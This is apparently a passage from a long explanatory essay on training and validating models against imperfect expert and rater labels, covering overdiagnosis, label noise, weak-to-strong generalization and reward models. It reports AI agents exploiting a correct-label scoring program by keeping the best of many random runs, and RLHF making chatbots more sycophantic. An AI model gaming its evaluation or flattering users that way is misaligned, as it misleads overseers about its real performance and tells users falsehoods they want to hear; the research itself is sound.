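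Doctors treat most people in whom they find cancer, so they rarely learn what the tumour would have done and can rarely identify an overdiagnosed patient. The evidence for overdiagnosis therefore comes from populations. Autopsies of American men in their seventies who had died of something else found prostate cancer in 36% of white men and 51% of black men. In the United States, diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast, rose from 10 per 100,000 in the late 1970s to 79 per 100,000 in 2008–2012. If half of the additional cases would have become invasive, finding them early should have prevented about 35 invasive cancers per 100,000. Instead, invasive breast cancer rose from 217 to 281 per 100,000. Other causes may have contributed to that rise, so it does not measure overdiagnosis exactly.

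Srivastava and colleagues put overdiagnosis at about 25% of the breast cancers that mammograms detect and 50–60% of the prostate cancers that a common blood test detects. The figures are uncertain. For breast cancer, observational studies give 5–50%, and three randomised screening trials give 11–22%.

Whether pathologists define cancer or only report it depends on whether "cancer" means a certain appearance on a slide or a lesion that will do harm. The profession decided which appearances count as cancer, much as specialists drew the lines between retinal grades, but that decision does not determine whether a lesion will do harm. Every pathologist could correctly apply the definition to a lesion that would never have troubled the patient. A model trained on their labels would learn to call such lesions cancer, and its answers would count as correct when tested against other pathologists'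 labels.

Adamson and Welch accept that a model trained on pathologists' diagnoses would be more consistent than people are, but they doubt that it would be better at telling which tumours are dangerous. They expect it to make overdiagnosis worse, because cheaper and faster reading lets doctors examine more tissue from more patients. In *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, a Miami Herald opinion article, they apply the argument to a Google Health mammogram system that learned from labels based on biopsies. If the system finds subtler abnormalities, doctors will take more biopsies of small, early lesions, on which pathologists disagree most.

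Adamson and Welch propose teaching the model where pathologists disagree. A diverse panel of pathologists would examine each biopsy in the training set, and the model would learn three categories: everyone says cancer, everyone says not cancer, and the panel disagrees. Patients whose biopsies fall in the disagreement category could consider less invasive treatment. Adamson and Welch also suggest that these patients have reason to be more optimistic than patients whose slides everyone calls cancer.

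The middle category would stop developers from presenting a close call as a certainty, but it has two weaknesses. First, a larger panel would put more lesions in it. Suppose 90% of pathologists would call a particular lesion cancer, and each panel member judges it independently. A panel of three would disagree about it 27% of the time, and a panel of ten 65% of the time. Second, the category misses harmless lesions on which everyone agrees. Of the roughly 150,000 prostate cancers that American doctors diagnose each year, Srivastava and colleagues estimate that 20–30% have a Gleason score of 6, a grade with little capacity to spread or kill. A panel could unanimously call such a tumour cancer, and the patient could still be overdiagnosed. Only evidence about how these tumours develop could show whether disagreement among pathologists is a good sign of harmlessness.

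### Ratings with no preference behind them

Even when a rater's own preference defines which of two answers is better, the recorded choice is a good target only if the rater has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have none. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study in which many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random replies. Researchers call these replies non-attitudes. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is why "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices.

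In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater had given identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The classification was also a judgement, since it depended largely on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the exchange.

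A second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how often raters contradict themselves. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests differed only in wording. In 71% of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

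In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict on whether each request was harmful, counting any score above the midpoint as "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline result is that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests, but that figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen mostly borderline requests, for which a small shift in scores can reverse a majority.

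It is also doubtful that the filter removes the right people. It treats raters as inconsistent if their scores within one theme, such as self-harm, vary about as much as their scores for requests picked at random. But the requests were designed to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should score a worried question about self-harm very differently from a request for instructions. The less consistent half also scored requests about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a lenient bias among people with unstable views, but some of those raters may have been judging each request on its merits. The paper leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

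Asking the same person the same question twice is a more direct test, and the paper recommends doing this for 5–8% of each rater's items. A score that the rater would not repeat is a poor standard for a model, even if preferences define the right answer. Repeating questions will not reveal whether one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, because both will look consistent. Raters can also fail to notice when someone has swapped their recorded choice for the opposite one.

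### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

A rater with settled views may still find two answers equally acceptable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two causes. An instruction is ambiguous if it leaves out the context needed to know what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects tests of language models that grade other models' outputs. Developers usually ask several people to rate each output, reduce their ratings to a single "gold label", and choose the AI judge that agrees with those labels most often.

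A form that allows only one answer can hide the fact that some raters find more than one reasonable. Suppose ten people must mark a comment as toxic or not toxic. Three think only "toxic" is reasonable, three think only "not toxic" is, and four think either is. If those four all pick "not toxic", it becomes the gold label by seven votes to three, even though seven of the ten consider "toxic" reasonable. An AI judge that also finds both answers reasonable but picks "toxic" fails to match the gold label, even though it shares the view of the largest group.

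The tester cannot tell this from the votes alone, because seven raters who firmly believed the comment was harmless would produce the same result. Guerdan and colleagues prove that a forced choice loses this information even if no rater makes a mistake. They propose having raters select every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. The tester then calculates the share of raters who included each option, which in the example is 70% for both "toxic" and "not toxic", and compares these shares with the AI judge's own. A simpler fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers fit.

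Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method selected AI judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The study's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported 34%, based on online comments that people had rated for toxicity, where "worse" meant agreeing less often with people's decisions about which comments to block.

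That collection contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the usual method picked the best of the five AI judges. At 30%, it picked Claude Sonnet 3.5, which matched 55% of the blocking decisions, while Mistral Small matched 84%. The difference is about a third, in line with the 34% headline figure. But Mistral Small matched only 6% of the decisions when the assumed share was zero, and all of them when it was 40%. A judge that flagged nearly every comment would produce the same pattern. The best judge therefore depended on how raters understood the question, and the developer would have to ask them to find out.

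### Whose judgement, and under what conditions

Where judgement defines correctness, agreement is the right target for a model, but the developer still has to say whose judgement it should match. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, describes a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. Five people read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and each gave a different answer. The official label became "approval" because two of the five had included it. A model trained on such labels predicted them better than 87% of the human raters did. It had learned the rule for combining people's answers, which doesn't mean it understood emotion better than they did. What the commenter felt is a separate question, and all five raters could have been wrong about it.

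A developer could train a model to imitate one named expert or to predict the full spread of people's answers. Both are legitimate targets, and the same output can be correct for one and wrong for the other. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends first checking whether raters disagree because some items are hard or because the raters hold different but coherent views. Averaging their answers makes sense for hard items with a single right answer, but it can hide the second kind of disagreement.

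The choice of raters matters too. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate requests as more harmful, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. These and similar traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, so a different group of raters would probably shift the average modestly. Who is competent to judge also depends on the question. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data labelling, cites research in which people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid online workers.

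Whether a judgement defines the right answer also depends on the conditions in which it is made. Suppose a rater spends a minute comparing two answers about a tax problem and picks the more confident one without checking either. The choice is correct by definition if "better" means whatever appeals to a reader within a minute, but it is only a prediction if "better" means the answer the reader would prefer after filing the tax return. If that prediction is wrong, other hurried raters may make the same mistake, and a reward model can learn it from them.

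## Which expert errors a model copies and which it averages away

A reward model trained on raters' judgments does not learn all of their mistakes, and the same is true of a model trained on doctors' decisions. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* (Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that a model cannot be better than its training labels, as did one of the developers Högberg interviewed. But the paper allows an exception for mistakes that are spurious, complex and rare, which a model may fail to reproduce. Much ordinary expert error fits that description, so a model can be more accurate than any of the people who taught it.

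### Why random errors cancel out

Suppose graders mislabel 20% of retinal photographs for reasons unrelated to what the photographs show. Among many near-identical photographs of damaged eyes, 80% then have the label "refer". Nothing in a photograph indicates whether its grader made a mistake, so a model can match the mistaken labels only by luck. It matches the most labels by answering "refer" for all of these photographs, which is also the right answer.

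To put this in general terms, let η be the probability that an eye with a given appearance needs referral, and ρ the share of labels that are wrong. A "refer" label is either a correct label on a damaged eye or a wrong label on a healthy one:

P(label is "refer") = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = ½ + (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½)

If ρ is below ½, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so the label is more likely than not to be "refer" exactly when the eye more likely than not needs referral. The best guess about the label is therefore also the best guess about the eye. Statisticians call the rule that makes the fewest errors the Bayes classifier. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) distinguishes the Bayes classifier for the true answers from a "corrupted" one for the noisy labels. The formula shows that the two coincide when every case has the same error rate and that rate is under 50%. The developer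 needs more labels to find the rule when the error rate is higher.

Error rates can also differ between cases. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that, when a case's appearance determines the right answer, the errors leave the best classifier unchanged if and only if the right label is the most common one for every kind of case. With many possible answers, this condition can hold even if most labels are wrong, as long as the wrong labels are spread across different answers. For a thousand categories with errors spread evenly among them, *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calculates that accuracy drops off only when more than 99.9% of the labels are noise.

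Shared errors violate this condition, and training can make them more frequent. Suppose experts miss an unusual form of a disease 60% of the time. A model that always gives the experts' most common answer will miss it every time.

Random errors can also do harm if they are more common in one direction than the other. Suppose 60 of 100 photographs that look alike need referral. If graders miss a fifth of those 60 at random and never flag a healthy eye, 48 of the 100 labels are "refer". The best prediction of the label is then "do not refer", although most of these patients need a specialist. A developer who knew how often graders miss damage could compensate by lowering the model's threshold. Without that knowledge, the labels do not determine the best classifier in most problems, according to *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023). One exception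 is a problem with two equally common classes.

Some expert errors on hard cases do almost no harm to training. Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, consider experts whose labels on similar cases split in the same proportions as the true answers. If 70 of 100 similar scans show disease, and experts call a random 70% of them diseased, their labels are as informative for training as the true answers. Several sets of such labels can be more informative than one set of true answers, because the split among experts shows how ambiguous each scan is.

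Whether an error averages out also depends on how many people did the labelling. Stowell, Kallassy and colleagues (2024) trained a network to measure dogs' hearts on ultrasound images (*Automated echocardiographic left ventricular dimension assessment in dogs using artificial intelligence*). Eighteen people labelled the training images, one person per image. Some experts habitually measured nearer the tip of the heart than their colleagues did, and the network tended to measure near the middle of the experts' range. If one expert had labelled every image, the network would presumably have learned that expert's habit.

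The researchers tested the network on 100 images that 13 experts each measured twice. In measurements of the wall between the heart's two lower chambers when the heart was relaxed, a single expert typically differed from the experts' average by 0.12 cm and the network by 0.11 cm. The network had averaged away some of the experts' individual habits and slips. But the reference standard was that average, and the same 13 experts had apparently labelled most of the training images, so the study could not have detected a mistake they all made.

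### A worked example with 1,000 scans

Both kinds of error occur in this invented set of 1,000 scans, each from a different patient. Of the patients, 800 are healthy, 150 have the typical form of a disease, and 50 have an atypical form that experts mistake for healthy tissue. Each expert also departs from the usual label at random in 5% of cases.

A copying model trained on many of these labels learns the experts' most common answer for each kind of scan. A truth-tracking model gives the correct answer for all three kinds. The table compares each model's answers with one expert's labels, using expected values.

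| Kind of scan | Number | Copying model's answer | Matches with the expert | Truth-tracking model's answer | Matches with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 800 | Healthy | 760 | Healthy | 760 |
| Typical disease | 150 | Diseased | 142.5 | Diseased | 142.5 |
| Atypical disease | 50 | Healthy | 47.5 | Diseased | 2.5 |
| All | 1,000 | | 950 (95.0%) | | 905 (90.5%) |

The copying model agrees with the expert on 95.0% of scans and finds 150 of the 200 diseased patients, or 75%. The truth-tracking model finds all 200 but agrees on only 90.5% of scans. The difference in agreement comes entirely from the atypical scans, where the truth-tracking model matches the expert only when a random slip gives the expert the right answer.

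An individual expert is correct on 90.5% of the scans, and the copying model is correct on 95.0%. The model outperforms every expert it was trained on because it averages away their random errors, but it reproduces their shared error in full.

Two experts would agree with each other on 90.5% of scans as well. A developer who compared these figures would find that the copying model agrees with experts better than they agree among themselves, while the perfect model looks like just another colleague. (The exact tie between the perfect model and a colleague is a coincidence, due to using 5% for both the atypical scans and the random slips.)

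Now suppose a developer tests a model on 200 of these scans without knowing which kind of model it is, and it matches the expert on 190. The likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule is

(0.950 / 0.905)¹⁹⁰ × (0.050 / 0.095)¹⁰ ≈ 16

Each match is slightly more probable if the model is copying, and each mismatch is about half as probable. A developer who began with even odds should now think the model is about 16 times as likely as not to be the one that misses a quarter of the disease. Having three experts vote on each scan would make the labels more consistent but leave the atypical scans marked healthy. Taking biopsies only from patients whose scans look suspicious would rarely include the patients with atypical scans.

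### Sensitivity and specificity against an imperfect standard

Medical studies usually report both sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. If a tester treats imperfect expert labels as the truth, the apparent sensitivity and specificity can each be higher or lower than the real values.

Let *p* be the share of patients who have the disease, Se and Sp the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and Re and Rp those of the experts who supply the reference standard. If the model and the experts make unrelated errors, then

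apparent sensitivity = [*p*·Se·Re + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)(1 − Rp)] / [*p*·Re + (1 − *p*)(1 − Rp)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − *p*)·Sp·Rp + *p*(1 − Se)(1 − Re)] / [(1 − *p*)·Rp + *p*(1 − Re)]

The denominator of the first fraction is the share of patients whom the experts label as diseased, rightly or wrongly. The numerator is the share whom both the experts and the model label as diseased. Multiplying Se by Re is valid only if the experts are no more likely to miss a diseased patient whom the model misses than one it finds.

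When errors are correlated, each product needs a correction. Let *c*₁ be the covariance among diseased patients, which is how often the model and the experts both flag such a patient minus how often they would do so if their errors were unrelated. Let *c*₀ be the same quantity among healthy patients. Then

apparent sensitivity = [*p*(Se·Re + *c*₁) + (1 − *p*)((1 − Sp)(1 − Rp) + *c*₀)] / [*p*·Re + (1 − *p*)(1 − Rp)]

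apparent specificity = [(1 − *p*)(Sp·Rp + *c*₀) + *p*((1 − Se)(1 − Re) + *c*₁)] / [(1 − *p*)·Rp + *p*(1 − Re)]

Positive covariances raise both figures without any improvement in the model. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a new test detects 80% of patients with the disease and the reference test detects 50%. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If their results among diseased patients have a correlation of 0.4, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%.

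In the 1,000-scan example, *p* is 0.2, and a single expert has a sensitivity of 72.5% and a specificity of 95%. The copying model and the expert both flag 71.3% of diseased patients. If their errors were unrelated, they would both flag 54.4%, so *c*₁ is about 0.17. The copying model never flags a healthy patient, so *c*₀ is zero.

| Model | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent specificity |
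|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 75% | 77.0% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Truth-tracking | 100% | 78.4% | 100% | 93.3% |

The truth-tracking model raises no false alarms. All 55 patients it flags against the expert's opinion are ill, and 47 or 48 of them have the atypical form. But when the two models are scored against the expert's labels, those 55 count as false alarms, so the truth-tracking model seems to raise far more than the other model while finding almost the same share of disease.

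Statisticians have methods for estimating a test's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested two of them in simulations. The better one, by Staquet and colleagues, recovered the true values when the test and the reference standard made independent errors and the reference standard's accuracy was already known. In a real study that compared a cell test for precancerous changes with biopsies that were only 74% sensitive, this method raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%. In the simulations, both methods failed when the test and the reference standard made correlated errors.

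On the 1,000 scans, Staquet's formula correctly gives the truth-tracking model a sensitivity of 100%. It wrongly gives the copying model 100% as well, because it attributes every disagreement to the expert's mistakes and cannot count the 50 patients whom both the model and the expert overlooked. It also puts the copying model's specificity at 106%. A careful tester would know from such an impossible figure that an assumption had failed, but the formula does not always produce one.

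Changing the accuracy measure does not help. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulated the effect of flawed reference labels on eight common measures and found that all of them could be misleading. Some researchers recommend one of these, the Matthews correlation coefficient, because a high value supposedly requires good performance on both classes, but Foody obtained a fairly high value for a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss.

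### Statistical models of a judge

A model trained to copy an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg published a study of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted that person's judgements as a weighted sum of the patient's scores. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, while the formulas' predictions averaged 0.31.

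The formula was fitted only to the psychologist's judgements, not to diagnoses. It did slightly better than the psychologist because it applied the psychologist's usual weights to every patient, whereas the psychologist's own weighting varied between patients. If the psychologist consistently gave one score too much weight, the formula did so too.

Robyn Dawes found the same effect in graduate admissions, where a formula fitted to a committee's ratings of applicants predicted their later success better than the committee did. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then tried formulas with random weights of the right sign. These often did about as well as the models of the judges, and sometimes better. Most of the benefit therefore came from applying any sensible formula consistently rather than from the judges' particular weights.

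These studies measured improvement against a patient's recorded diagnosis or a professor's later rating of a student, not against the judge's own decisions. The diagnoses and ratings are also human judgements, but they came from other people who had more information. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, organisations now use machine learning to assist experts in large part because research has shown that statistical models predict better than people.

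### Chess models that beat the players they imitate

Chess has a much clearer test of correctness because games have winners. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models only to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated at most 1,000 or 1,300 played at a level of about 1,500.

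The models outplayed the players they learned from only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely option. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator plays each move as often as the players did, including their blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their idealised assumptions, such a model can never beat the best of those players. Near zero, the model nearly always plays the move it considers most likely, which amounts to a majority vote among the players, so a blunder that one player in ten would make disappears. Lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, and by more than five in some positions.

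A third model, whose teachers had ratings of up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player is roughly a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1,500-rated player is not a 2,000-rated player who makes random slips. Consistent with this, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets that included stronger players. If the explanation is right, many of the mistakes that remain at 1,500 are ones that most players at that level make, and a majority vote preserves them. The paper describes what it observed as "just denoising of errors", not as evidence of new reasoning.

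The researchers knew the models had surpassed their teachers because they tested each model in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program whose levels have known ratings, rather than on how well the model predicted its teachers' moves.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with errors they could control. They invented a large set of connected facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Each false belief was a random substitution, so the wrong answers were spread across many alternatives, and the right answer was more common than any one of them.

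Abreu and colleagues point out that people often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote does not work. A model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know, because knowledgeable people then supply more of the text on each subject. It can also combine facts that no single expert knew together, such as who founded a company and where that founder was born. The first effect can overcome a shared error, but only if the training data include enough people who do not make it.

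### Weaker models as teachers of stronger ones

In late 2023, OpenAI researchers asked what happens when the student starts out more capable than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that surpass them. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

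(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the large model with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students almost always outperformed their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. When students predicted which chatbot replies people would prefer, they typically recovered only about 10%. The labels treated as correct for that task were raters' choices, so the experiment could not reveal mistakes the raters shared.

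The students also picked up some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they sometimes gave the same wrong answer. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the teacher's errors. A developer who has only the teacher's labels cannot see that decline. On the language tasks, choosing when to stop training with the correct labels recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap than choosing with the teacher's labels. That difference directly measures the performance a developer loses by validating a model against the source of its training labels.

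A smaller experiment in the same paper separated the two kinds of error. The researchers used science questions and three kinds of flawed label:

- The first set came from a teacher that used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student hardly improved on the teacher.
- The second set was just as inaccurate, but its errors were random changes to the correct labels. The student became much more accurate than the labels.
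- For the third set, the researchers added random errors to the labels of a teacher of the first kind. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the teacher had before they added the errors.

The third result is the 1,000-scan example in miniature, since training removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

The main experiments are harder to fit into this division. The small models' mistakes followed patterns, yet the students avoided some of them, and larger students copied fewer. A large model has already learned a lot from its earlier training on text, so a limited number of labels may show it what the task is without teaching it the teacher's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%, and attributes the gain to the two knowing different things.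 *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other advantages theorists have proposed for the student, such as greater capacity, stronger penalties on complicated solutions, and stopping training before it absorbs the teacher's errors.

These results are evidence that flawed labels need not produce a flawed model, but they are less reassuring for models that learn from people. Burns and colleagues warn that future models, having trained on so much human writing, may be very good at predicting what humans will think and say, which could make their human teachers' mistakes easy to copy. They add that a model trained on unlimited labels, with no other pressure on it, should end up imitating its teachers perfectly.

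Later work has also found limits. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined hundreds of versions of models from two language model families, saved at different stages of initial training. Only the later versions surpassed their teachers. In their mathematical model, the student improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the teacher's bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly finds that if both the teacher's labels and the student's earlier training data are biased, combining them does not generally give the right answer, however much data there is.

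In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better training methods. On a dataset of preferences between chat replies, the agents recovered 97% of the gap, while two of the human researchers had reached 23% after a week of tuning existing methods. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that held the correct labels, and some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping whichever scored best. One of their best methods brought no significant improvement in a test on a production model. Even the methods that worked without this exploit were selected using a score that someone with only the weak teacher's labels could not compute.

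*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) examines how many correct labels a developer needs to determine whether a teacher is worth learning from. It studies students simple enough to analyse exactly and shows that a student inherits only the parts of a teacher's error that it can represent. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The developer cannot determine which situation applies by comparing teachers, because their disagreements reveal nothing about the error they share. Li and Cai also construct two cases in which the teachers give identical answers to every question but the truth differs, so that a teacher worth learning from in one case is harmful in the other. A modest number of correct labels can distinguish these cases, but no amount of unlabelled data can. The number of labels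 needed depends on how many questions about the teachers remain unresolved, regardless of how complex the student is.

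## Preference learning: reward models tested against the raters who trained them

A label in preference learning records which of two answers a rater picked, but developers usually want to know which answer would serve people better. A rater's choice depends on both what the rater wants and the mistakes the rater makes, and a record of choices does not separate the two. A biopsy can sometimes show that a radiologist misread an X-ray, but there is no comparable test for what a person really wants.

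### Wants and mistakes behind the same choice

The researcher Paul Christiano calls a simplified version of this difficulty the easy goal inference problem. In it, the developer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. The table includes the person's answers to any question, so interviews would add nothing. Christiano considers even this problem wide open, and thinks it is still very hard when the person makes fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

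Better prediction does not help, because the table already predicts the person perfectly. Christiano writes that "a perfectly accurate model will take us exactly to human mimicry." To do better than the person, a system needs information about which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, and the table does not contain it.

Suppose a rater compares answers about whether a home remedy cures an infection. In each pair, one answer is friendly and the other is curt, and the rater always picks the friendly one, whether or not it is true. At least three explanations fit:

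| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | Predicted choice | Answer that would serve the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Takes a friendly tone as a sign of truth | Friendly | The true one |
| Friendly answers | Makes no mistakes | Friendly | The friendly one |
| Curt answers | Always picks the less wanted answer | Friendly | The curt one |

The explanation that the rater wants curt answers is absurd, but the rater's choices are consistent with it. The other two explanations are believable, and they lead to different answers whenever the friendly answer is false.

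Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour, mistakes included. Observers see only the behaviour π = *p*(*R*). Now define a reversed planner −*p*, which does with any wants what *p* would do with the opposite wants. Then

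(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

Someone who pursues a reward function *R* fairly well behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite of *R* but systematically acts against that preference. Without some assumption about how the person turns goals into actions, their behaviour fits any reward function. An AI acting for the person could not avoid the risk of a large loss by being cautious, because for every course of action, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

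When several explanations fit equally well, people usually choose the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the planner and the wants adds only a few symbols, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as the one on which people want to do exactly what they do and never make a mistake. That explanation needs only a description of the behaviour and a line or two of code, and every other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A sensible explanation must include more, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for a box of chocolates, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that sensible explanations are more complex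 in this way but do not prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation.

Two explanations can predict the same choices by a rater but imply opposite actions for a developer who wants to act on the rater's wants without the rater's mistakes. This answers the objection that the argument would also apply to physics, where simplicity still works well as a guide. A physicist could also reverse two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel out, but could use either version to predict where a planet will be.

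People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and they hope the task can still be done with a minimal set of them and enough data. In the example, it is enough to assume that a person who asks about an infection wants a true answer.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that inferred people's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their paths through a simple grid world. It allowed for false beliefs and for a tendency to overvalue rewards that are close at hand. The program made the same kinds of inferences as people who saw the same paths. This agreement shows that the program and the human judges share assumptions, but leaves open whether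 those assumptions are true. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains why a better test is hard to arrange. Researchers cannot look up a person's real reward function, and if they are wrong about which errors people make, they "would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences". The paper therefore ran its tests on simulated people whose preferences the researchers had chosen.

Economists often use a simpler model of error. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) assumes that a person has a fixed preference and, in any choice between two options, some chance of picking the wrong one. If the person is always more likely to pick the preferred option, enough repeated choices reveal the preference. Christiano accepts that simple error models like this work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running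 a company.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual method of training reward models relies on an equally simple assumption about error. It comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(rater picks *y* over *y*′) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The reward model is trained to minimize −log σ(*r*(picked) − *r*(rejected)) for each recorded choice, where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts a two-point lead into an 88% chance of being picked. This quantity depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

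In this model, raters err only by chance, most often when two answers are close in quality. If raters share a bias, the model can't separate it from quality, so the bias becomes part of the score. Suppose a true answer that corrects the user deserves a score one point higher than a false answer that agrees with the user, but raters overrate agreement by 1.5 points. They then pick the false answer with probability σ(0.5), or 62%, and a well-trained reward model scores it half a point higher. Raters who ignored truth and favored agreement by half a point would produce the same labels.

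The held-out comparisons contain the same rater bias. In pairs of this kind, raters preferred the false answer 62% of the time, so the reward model, which always ranks the false answer first, gets a pairwise accuracy of 62%. A model that always ranked the true answer first would get 38%.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that raters have a preference to report, which Ghafouri and colleagues dispute. Developers seldom publish figures that would help readers judge this assumption. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers in this area, most of which gave no statistics on agreement between raters.

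### How a rater's liking for agreement enters the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot to score well with a reward model that has learned from people's choices. Researchers have often found that chatbots are more sycophantic after RLHF, meaning that they more often endorse a user's belief even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this should happen.

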